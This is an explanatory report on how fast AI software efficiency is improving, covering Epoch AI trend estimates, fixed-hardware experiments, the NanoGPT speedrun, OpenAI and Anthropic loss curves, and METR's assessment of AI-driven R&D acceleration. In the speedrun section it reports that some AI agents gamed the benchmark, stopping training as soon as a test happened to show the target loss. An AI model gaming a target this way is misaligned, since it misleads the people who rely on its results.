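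Reasoning models are the most likely cause of the acceleration, although OpenAI released the first ones, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after the estimated change in slope. Epoch AI fitted a line that could change slope but not jump, so a sudden jump in capabilities that September could have made the estimated date too early. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve and found that two separate lines worked best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others.

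Later models have stayed close to the faster trend. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. That is 29 points more than o1-mini scored two years earlier.

The speed-up may not extend to every ability. Epoch AI found it in three of four measures: the ECI, METR's task lengths and an index of mathematics tests. All three depend heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers and developers can easily apply reinforcement learning. The fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. Tone and style are hard to check automatically, so a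 rise in the ECI is weak evidence that models' control over them has improved faster.

Faster capability growth alone also does not show that software improved faster, because training compute was growing too. A rough calculation can separate their effects. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart on the ECI and 0.84 units apart on Ho and colleagues' scale, so their k of 0.168 equals about 4 ECI points. If training compute grew fivefold each year the whole time, it added 4 × ln 5 = 6.4 points a year. That leaves 1.9 points a year from software before the bend and 9.1 after it, or gains of 1.6 and 9.7 times a year.

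These figures are only illustrative because they count every gain that training compute does not explain as software progress, including gains from the extra computing that reasoning models use for each answer. But they show that a doubling in the rate of capability growth could reflect a much larger change in the rate of software progress.

### Falling prices for the same performance

Prices are another indicator of efficiency, since developers publish them even when they keep training compute secret. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price of reaching fixed scores on six benchmarks fell over three years. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across all the scores, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900, and the steepest falls were so recent that they may not last.

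Those prices are per token, so a low-priced model can still be expensive to run if it writes ten times as many tokens. *The Price of Progress* (2025) therefore compares the cost of running whole benchmarks. That cost fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year for leading models in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering.

Cheaper hardware and lower profit margins also reduce prices. To remove these effects, the researchers looked only at open models, which any company can host, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. That left a gain of about 3 times a year from software.

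This matches the 2024 estimate for pretraining, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both figures beside a guess of about 4 times a year by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because the price estimate covers running finished models, while the 2024 estimate covers training them. Efficiency in one can improve without the other. For example, developers can train a smaller network on more text to make it cheaper to run.

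### What else counts as software

In Ho and colleagues' formula, b contains everything that affects a model's score apart from its estimated training compute. Better data is probably a large part of b. Developers now filter their training text carefully and add artificial examples of the tasks they want models to do well. DeepSeek-V3 came out nearly six years after GPT-2, so if efficiency improved 10 times a year, its methods would be almost a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Anson Ho doubts that changes to the network could explain so much, since the two designs are fairly similar.

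Better data counts as software progress, but companies have to pay for it. Ho notes that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. Some measured software progress therefore depends on growing budgets, much as buying chips does.

Undisclosed compute is another problem. Epoch AI estimates GPT-5's training compute at about 6.6×10²⁵ FLOP, but the true figure could be anywhere from a third of that to three times as much. A threefold error changes b by 0.168 × ln 3 = 0.18, which is about seven months of software progress at the estimated rate. For some models, including GPT-4o, Epoch AI could estimate compute only from benchmark scores. These estimates can't be used to measure software progress because they already assume how compute and scores are related.

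Published compute totals also often omit post-training. For Grok 4, Epoch AI thought reinforcement learning could have used between a tenth as much compute as pretraining and an equal amount. Totals usually leave out the compute used to generate artificial training text or to train a larger model for distillation, too. When developers use more of this uncounted compute, their software appears to improve faster than it does.

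Training aimed at benchmarks can have the same effect. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing nine recent benchmarks for which major developers had reported scores with ten for which they had not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, about a fifth of a year's progress at the frontier. The difference was not statistically significant, because random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large.

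That result makes it unlikely that benchmark training explains most of the measured progress, but the check is crude. A developer can train for a test without publishing its score, and practice on one mathematics test may raise scores on others. Neither would produce a gap between the two groups, even if the models had improved much less at ordinary work than on the tests.

### Software beside hardware

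The table compares the main estimates of software progress with the growth of hardware and of total computing power. Figures in brackets are the reported ranges, which researchers calculated in different ways.

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | What improves or grows | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, pretraining only | 3 times (1.5 to 64) | 7.6 months | Text prediction for a given training compute | 2024 estimate |
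| Software, frontier models | 6 times (1 to 50) | 4.6 months | Capability for a given training compute | Ho and colleagues |
| Software, including all post-training | 10 times (2 to 50) | 3.6 months | Capability for a given training compute | Anson Ho's best guess |
| Software, catching up | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 3 months | Efficiency in matching an existing model | MIRI |
| Software, running models | 3 times | 7.6 months | Test performance for a given running cost | *The Price of Progress* |
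| Hardware | 1.49 times (1.36 to 1.66) | 1.7 years | Chip performance per dollar | Epoch AI |
| Hardware and spending | 2.5 times | 9 months | Computing power sold each quarter | Epoch AI |
| Hardware and spending | 5 times | 5.2 months | Training compute of frontier language models | Epoch AI |

Every central estimate of software progress is well above the growth rate of chip performance per dollar. If software efficiency grows by a factor of 6 a year, it doubles about 4.5 times as often as chip performance per dollar. Even at the bottom of Ho's 80% range, software would improve faster than hardware. It would improve more slowly only at the lowest ends of some statistical intervals, where efficiency grows by a factor of 1 to 1.1 a year.

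The comparison with training compute is much closer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that training compute grows about fivefold a year, compared with algorithmic gains of 2 to 6 times a year. That range is too wide to tell whether better software or larger training runs contributed more to recent models.

If, over a year, software efficiency rose sixfold and chips delivered 1.49 times as much computation per dollar, the cost of training a model of fixed capability would fall by a factor of about 9.

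A faster chip helps with almost any model, while a software gain can be much smaller in small training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an estimated 22,000-fold software gain over ten years with a 32-fold gain from Moore's law. However, it finds that the software gain could be as low as 20-fold in training runs of only 10¹⁶ FLOP.

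## Experiments with the hardware held fixed

Experiments can measure software progress without subtracting the effect of larger training runs. If researchers give an old and a new method the same computing power, text and target, only the method can explain why one reaches the target sooner. They can also change one thing at a time, which isn't possible when comparing models that companies released years apart.

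The drawback of these experiments is that they use tiny networks, because testing dozens of variants at the scale of GPT-4 would cost as much as training dozens of GPT-4s. Researchers assume, or hope, that the results carry over to large ones. Most of these experiments also keep the dataset fixed and measure only how well a model predicts text, so they leave out the gains from better data and from post-training.

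### Swapping out one innovation at a time

Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT took this approach in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They started with a modern 3.6-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots. They replaced one component at a time with an alternative, usually an older one, and retuned the learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the parameters. Then they compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

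Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 200. Each training run took roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4's training took more than ten billion times as much.

| Newer method | Older method | What it affects | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each block | Normalising after it | Keeps activations in a stable range | 1.87 |
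| AdamW | Stochastic gradient descent | Rule for adjusting the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding | Sinusoidal encoding | Marks the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU | GeLU | Function applied inside each layer | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm | LayerNorm | Formula for normalising | 1.09 |
| Cosine schedule | Earlier schedules | Changes the learning rate during training | Under 1.05 |

No single change halved the compute needed, and the changes combined saved less than their separate gains suggested. The researchers built a "retro" transformer with the older normalisation, position encoding, activation function and learning-rate schedule. Based on the separate gains multiplied together, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. (Raw training curves, without the researchers' curve fitting, give 2.7.) This is probably because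 an old component does worse in a network designed around newer ones, which the researchers compare to putting a Model T engine in a modern car.

They also tested an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before transformers appeared in 2017, and found the modern transformer 7.9 times as efficient. For three advances that are hard to test at this size, they used estimates from other research: a gain of about 2 times for mixture-of-experts networks, which use only some of their parameters for each token, 3 times for better datasets and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying the four gains gives 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76. The 2024 estimate of 22,000 is almost 300 times as large.

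### From LSTMs to transformers

Most of the missing gain may appear only in larger training runs. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, so it tends to lose details from early in the text. In a transformer, each token can draw directly on every earlier one.

Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at many sizes, with up to 29 million parameters, and fitted a curve to the best loss for each amount of compute C:

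LSTM: loss = 1.9 + 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

retro transformer: loss = 1.9 + 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

The constant 1.9 is an estimate of the lowest loss any model could reach on this text. The transformer has the larger exponent, so its loss falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with C. Dividing that by C gives the gain:

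gain ≈ 7.7×10⁻⁵ × C^0.328

The gain roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in compute:

| Compute used to train the transformer | Compute an LSTM would need to match it |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP | 6 times as much |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP | 29 times as much |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 130 times as much |
| 10²² FLOP | 1,300 times as much |

A researcher who compared the two only at 10¹⁵ FLOP would have seen a useful but unremarkable improvement. The last two rows are extrapolations because the largest transformers in the experiments used about 2×10¹⁷ FLOP.

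### Chinchilla's balance of size and data

The other change with a growing gain concerns how to divide compute between a larger network and more text. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most additional compute into larger networks. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind found that this left large networks short of text, and trained a model called Chinchilla with a better balance. They estimated the loss of a network with N parameters trained on D tokens as

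loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

With 10²³ FLOP, the 2020 rule gives a network of 222 billion parameters trained on only 75 billion tokens of text. The network's limited size adds 0.06 to the loss and the limited text adds 0.37, bringing the loss to 2.12. The best balance under the formula is about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, which lowers the loss to 2.0. A developer who balanced size and text this way could reach 2.12 with about a seventh of the compute.

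This saving also depends on scale. With 10²⁰ FLOP, the same formula gives a gain of only 1.2.

### The total and what drives it

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results for a training run of 1.3×10²² FLOP, their figure for 2023. They estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers sized by the 2020 rule, a 3.7-fold gain from Chinchilla's balance and a 2.6-fold gain from the other innovations. Multiplied together, these give a gain of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year since 2012. Counted in doublings, the first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, account for 88% of the total, and the switch to transformers alone accounts for 72%.

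The researchers infer that growth in compute may drive much of what people count as software progress. A laboratory that adopted the transformer in 2017 and never improved its methods again would still have become more efficient relative to LSTMs every year, because it trained larger models. In the researchers' example, a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers appears to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but it shows no improvement when compared with ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of 2.

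An earlier version of the paper reported a 6,930-fold total gain. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses that version's results to estimate that the gain would have been only 155-fold if every training run had used about 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is 1.58 times a year, barely faster than the recent growth in chip performance per dollar, which was 1.49 times a year.

### Limits of the extrapolation

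The estimate of 3,360 extends the fitted curves to training runs about 65,000 times larger than any in the experiments, so a small error in the exponents changes it a great deal. When the researchers made the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. That is 1.8 to 2.6 times per year, so the annual rate is less sensitive to the exponents than the total. The two scale-dependent changes supplied most of the gain across this range.

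The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because developers have spent years learning how to train large transformers, while there is little research on scaling up LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap, as they did for stochastic gradient descent. Researchers long thought it was inherently worse than Adam for training transformers, but later work found that the right settings made the difference very small.

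Other errors could make scale dependence look less important than it is. Gundlach and colleagues assume that mixture-of-experts networks always give a gain of about 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites two later analyses, one with a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and the other with a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Their estimates differ, but in both analyses the gain grows with compute.

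The experiments also cover methods only up to 2023, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning depends on scale in the same way. Forethought thinks it probably does, because a model has to succeed at a task occasionally before training can reinforce the success, and small models may almost never succeed. No experiment has yet measured how the gain from reinforcement learning changes with compute.

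### The NanoGPT speedrun

A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun provides a longer record of software progress on fixed hardware. Participants compete to train a small language model to a target loss in the least time, using a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model is about the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters), and the target loss of 3.28 corresponds to giving the correct token a probability of about 1 in 27. Participants may change the network, the training method and the code, but not the source of the text or the target loss.

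The record stood at about 45 minutes in May 2024. By April 2026, participants had brought it below 2 minutes in 82 recorded steps, a 33-fold speedup. That averages about 6-fold a year, but the pace was very uneven. The time fell to about 3 minutes by January 2025 and, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, stayed near there until July. From January 2025 to April 2026 it fell by 57%, a speedup of about twofold a year.

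Early participants could progress quickly because they were catching up with published research. METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by where their main idea came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing ideas made it 3.0 times faster, and new inventions made it 1.6 times faster. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones.

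Gundlach corrects for this catching up by counting from 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2. The roughly 30-fold speedup is then spread over seven years, which works out to about 1.6 times a year. The LSTM and transformer experiments at similar scale gave almost the same rate, 1.58 times a year, though they cover different years. Gundlach also estimates that nearly all the time saved came from performing fewer operations, and that running the chips more efficiently contributed a factor of only about 1.1.

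Gundlach estimates that improvements in the training text and how developers use it add roughly another factor of 10, which would raise the total rate to about 2.2 times a year. This estimate is less certain because OpenAI never published the details of GPT-2's training.

Andrej Karpathy, whose training code set the speedrun's starting time, calculated that the cost of training the largest GPT-2 fell from $43,000 in 2019 to $73 (quoted in Willison 2026). That is a factor of 600 in seven years, or 2.5 times a year, but it includes the effect of cheaper computing. Gundlach estimates that hardware became about ten times cheaper per operation, which leaves a factor of 60, or 1.8 times a year.

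### Do speedrun methods work in larger models?

Some inventions from the speedrun also work in much larger models. The best known is Muon, an optimizer (a rule for adjusting a network's parameters during training). The Chinese developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it in models thousands of times larger than the speedrun's.

However, Muon's advantage may shrink as networks grow. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) carefully tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers and compared them on networks of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. To reach the same loss as the fastest optimizers, including Muon, AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much text on the smallest networks, but only 1.1 times as much on the largest.

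Careless comparisons can make a new method look much better than it is. Wen and colleagues found that adjusting only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe could double training speed. Many published claims of a twofold improvement may therefore reflect badly tuned baselines.

*Tune the Baseline First* (2026) finds that proper tuning removes about 90% of the small-scale gain from scaled weight decay, a change to Muon. The remaining gain grew from about 10% to 21% of the original gap as the number of active parameters increased eightfold. A test at one size therefore can't show whether a method's advantage will grow or shrink with scale.

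The speedrun's second track, for a network of 350 million parameters, provides a modest check. Gundlach finds similar but slightly smaller gains there than on the main track. Some of the tricks, such as settings tuned for one network, probably work only at one size. The networks on the two tracks differ less than threefold in parameters, which is too small a difference to rule out the kind of growth seen with transformers.

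### The cost of a 1% speedup

The speedrun has also become a test of whether AI agents can produce software progress themselves. In July 2026, METR (2026) used it to introduce the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents achieve more than humans on smaller budgets, but they tend to find the easy improvements quickly and then stall, so humans achieve more on larger ones.

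To estimate the human labor involved, METR interviewed two leading participants. They recalled spending about 142 hours on six records that together sped up training by 9.8%, or 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each record, then scaled those estimates up to match what the participants remembered, which gave about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, each 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. This cost stayed roughly constant as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5.

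That figure is very uncertain. It leaves out most of the research that participants borrowed from, as well as time spent on general thinking, which one of the two put at around 500 hours over the year. It also excludes the cost of computing, which was small because participants ran most of their experiments on a single chip.

Six AI models then worked on the code alone, starting from record 78, with a time of 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running 32 H100 chips. METR reran their solutions many times to separate real improvements from chance:

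| Model | Confirmed speedup | Expenditure horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | None | $0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | None | $0 |
| GPT-5.5 | About 1% | $2,300 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | About 1.5% | $3,300 |

The other two models, including GPT-5.2, also made real improvements. The lowest horizon among the four successful models was $600. For comparison, METR values all the human work on the speedrun at about $250,000.

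These horizons depend heavily on the assumed human cost. If a 1% speedup cost $1,000 in human work, Opus 4.8's horizon would be $120 and GPT-5.5's $160. At $10,000, they would be $14,400 and $9,400. The agents were wasteful, with experiments making up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, but METR thinks a more economical setup would not have changed the horizons much.

The speedrun's maintainer judged that about 70% of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept. Those ideas accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer's favourite was GPT-5.5's redesign of the code that loads the text. Most of the rest was adjusting settings, which is less likely to help with other models. Some changes exploited the exact target, for example by stopping as soon as a test happened to show a loss of 3.28.

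### Newer agents

METR's test did not include Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* reports. The AI company Prime Intellect has tested all three on another track of the speedrun, where participants can change little besides the optimizer and its settings. This track counts training steps instead of time.

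In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models without internet access started from a method that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600. Fable 5 reached 2,726 after almost nine days, closing 82% of the gap to the human record, and Opus 5 closed 54%. Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's test, closed 39%, and GPT-5.5 closed 8%. Newer agents would therefore probably have longer expenditure horizons than the agents METR tested, although step counts can't be converted directly into dollars.

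Almost all the models found similar ideas, so the difference came mainly from how carefully they experimented. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and retried rejected ideas after changing other parts of the method. Weaker models often abandoned an idea after one bad result, or blamed it for failures caused by their own programming errors.

None of the 18 models invented a fundamentally new method. An earlier test, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), showed the same weakness more directly. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, which could read other participants' submissions, both beat the human record of 2,990 steps by combining and tuning known methods over about 10,000 training runs. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

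## Records from inside the laboratories

The speedrun networks are far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, and outsiders who study commercial models often have to guess how much compute went into them. AI companies know these figures but rarely publish them. In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released some of their internal measurements, and Anthropic let METR study a much larger set of records.

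### OpenAI's loss curve

On November 22, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, is the quantity speedrun participants try to lower. OpenAI measures it before reinforcement learning, on text the model did not see in training.

Taking e^(−loss) turns the loss back into a typical probability for the correct token:

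| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| A model OpenAI used for mathematics research | 0.76 | 47% |

These losses are far below the speedrun's target of 3.28, partly because OpenAI measured them on its own code, which is more predictable than web pages.

OpenAI links these small differences to large changes in ability. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation, and GPT-4 could reason usefully in steps. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and it began getting groundbreaking results when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further major abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

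This is a loose correlation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that everything about the models was improving over time, so the lower loss may not have caused the jump in mathematics.

### The steep fall in 2026

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the pretraining losses of the 13 models OpenAI had listed. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the calculation.

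Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's next range would take five or six months at the faster rate and roughly three years at the slower one.

The factor of seven depends heavily on the slow period, when the loss did not fall steadily. GPT-4's loss was 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, but o3, released two years after GPT-4, lowered it by only another 0.008. thezvi observes that even GPT-5.2 was close to GPT-4, and that pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Starting the comparison at GPT-4 could therefore make the acceleration look much greater than sevenfold. Over the whole period of about three and a half years, however, the loss fell from 0.91 to 0.76, an average of 0.04 a year, which is only twice the slow rate.

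The long average is the fairer measure if the 2026 models drew on work from earlier years. In *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that they did. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw writes that OpenAI had also failed to scale up pretraining during those two years, so once it solved the problem, it could use its accumulated ideas and spare computing power together. gw considers this the default explanation but does not claim it is certain.

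OpenAI similarly attributes the steep fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, although AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. Extra compute is not software progress, but OpenAI's post does not give the training compute behind each point, so nobody outside the company can separate its effect from that of research.

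The measurements may also be misleading. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. thezvi doubts that this explains the curve but considers it possible.

Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, and it may not have corrected for this. Suppose a file has 100,000 tokens under the old system and 95,000 under the new one. A model that predicts the file as well as before has the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its average loss per token rises from 0.91 to 0.96. Such a change could hide progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. It would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed the system again.

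Microsoft avoided this problem by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokens. The model scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggested that companies that use different tokens could report the loss per byte of text instead.

Even a perfect loss curve would be hard to turn into a rate of software progress, because no model can predict text with complete certainty and nobody knows the lowest possible loss. In DeepMind's Chinchilla formula, the part of the loss above this floor shrinks in proportion to C^(−0.154) when developers balance network size and data well. If the same held for OpenAI's code, the increase in effective compute needed to go from 0.91 to 0.76 would be

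((0.91 − floor) / (0.76 − floor))^6.5

This comes to about 19 times with a floor of 0.5 and about 3,400 times with a floor of 0.7. The numbers are only illustrative because the Chinchilla formula describes other text, but the same published losses could reflect very different amounts of progress.

### Anthropic's curve and the gains that loss misses

Pachocki proposed using loss to set common limits on AI development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve but argued that loss alone leaves out too much.

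The curve runs from Claude 1, released in 2023, to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 reports that the November model has a much lower loss than earlier ones and a clearly higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest released model. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

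Kaplan compared losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家 gives the figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models are almost equally good at predicting text, yet o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. The same effect is smaller in Claude models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

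Comparing GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o gives a rough idea of what the same gain would have required from pretraining. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its score was 10 points higher. At that ratio, a gain of 22 points would need the loss to fall by about 0.06, which would have taken nearly three years at the pace before 2026. OpenAI released o3 only 11 months after GPT-4o.

So OpenAI's software kept improving while its loss curve was flat between 2023 and 2025, but the improvements had moved to areas that the curve can't measure. Some of o3's lead also came from computing power, since reinforcement learning needs its own compute and reasoning models use more compute for each answer.

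### Training runs below 10²⁶ FLOP

Kaplan also wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. The main evidence is that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that many took far less and that they include models that advanced the frontier.

GPT-4, released in 2023, was trained with an estimated 2.1×10²⁵ FLOP, so these Claude models used less than five times as much compute. In the rough conversion used earlier for Epoch AI's index, multiplying training compute by e (about 2.7) adds 4 points, so a fivefold increase adds about 6. The best score has recently risen by that much about every five months. Training compute can therefore explain only a small part of the lead that a 2026 frontier model in this group has over GPT-4.

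McCandlish's figure covers a single training run, not the experiments that led to the final recipe. For Olmo 3, those experiments used more compute than the final runs. Anthropic hasn't published the exact total for each model, so outsiders can't calculate a yearly rate from its statement. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which is consistent with companies spending heavily on finding better methods and comparatively little on each final run.

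Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high, which could affect the statistical estimates of software progress. If they were too high by a larger factor for each new model, outside researchers credited too much of the improvement to compute and too little to software. If the factor stayed the same, the estimated yearly rate of software progress would not change.

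### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed outside look at a laboratory's records is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before and, if so, whether AI was the reason.

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29 and held about 15 interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis. The METR staff saw measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, unreleased models' scores and Anthropic's forecasts for future models, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a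 German translation of METR's summary.

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its staff judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

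With public models alone, the scores could reflect a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, followed by a return to the old pace. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi argues that the unreleased models rule this out. He also notes that an earlier Anthropic estimate, made without the newest unreleased models, was about 1.7.

A one-time jump combined with faster growth is still possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old pace also matches the data well. The distinction matters for forecasts because only faster growth keeps adding to the lead.

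| Way of measuring | Growth since October 2025, relative to before | Source |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | METR |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times | Bot Mutiny |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times | Bot Mutiny |
| A jump at Mythos, then faster growth | 1.63 times after the jump | dprkay |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may train its models less for benchmarks than its competitors do.

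METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. If so, the cause must be better methods, data or post-training, all of which count as software progress. The size of the increase in software efficiency is much less clear. The recent trend in METR's chart is 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025. At 4 points for each e-fold increase in compute, the extra 14 points a year would mean that the annual growth factor for software efficiency had become about 30 times larger. No published estimate is close to that, so the conversion probably fails when much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning. It was derived from models that differed only in pretraining compute.

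### A late start on reasoning models

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) compares individual companies' progress on Epoch AI's index and argues that Anthropic may have sped up because it was catching up with OpenAI. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but it doubled in late 2025.

Each company doubled its pace once. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration on top of the first, nostalgebraist reasons, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as before 2024. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning could explain both changes if Anthropic adopted it later. Nobody credited the 2024 change to AI coding assistants, because they were not yet good enough.

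In Kaplan's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7 points higher than its predecessor with almost the same loss, so Anthropic was already making some gains of this kind before October 2025. The catch-up explanation therefore holds only if Anthropic later expanded reinforcement learning by much more. Anthropic's unpublished records might show whether it did.

METR partly agrees with the objection. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the late 2025 acceleration. It also says that one reason its estimate could be too high is that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

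### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's best guess, which it calls substantially uncertain, is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If growth rose to 1.9 times the old pace, AI assistance would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. Without it, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old pace.

Some of the support comes from informal Slack polls and interviews with Anthropic's employees. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that those using the most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what employees had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considers such reports hard to interpret because people can't easily judge how long a task would have taken without help, and they may now take on tasks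 they would once have skipped as not worth the time.

A simple model shows how far 12-fold productivity is from a doubling of progress. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which both labour and compute for experiments contribute to research:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With research compute fixed, 12 times as much effective labour would make progress 12^0.55 = 3.9 times as fast. Making labour about 3.5 times as productive would be enough to double the pace. Either the employees' estimates are too high, or AI helps most with work that matters less to the final model.

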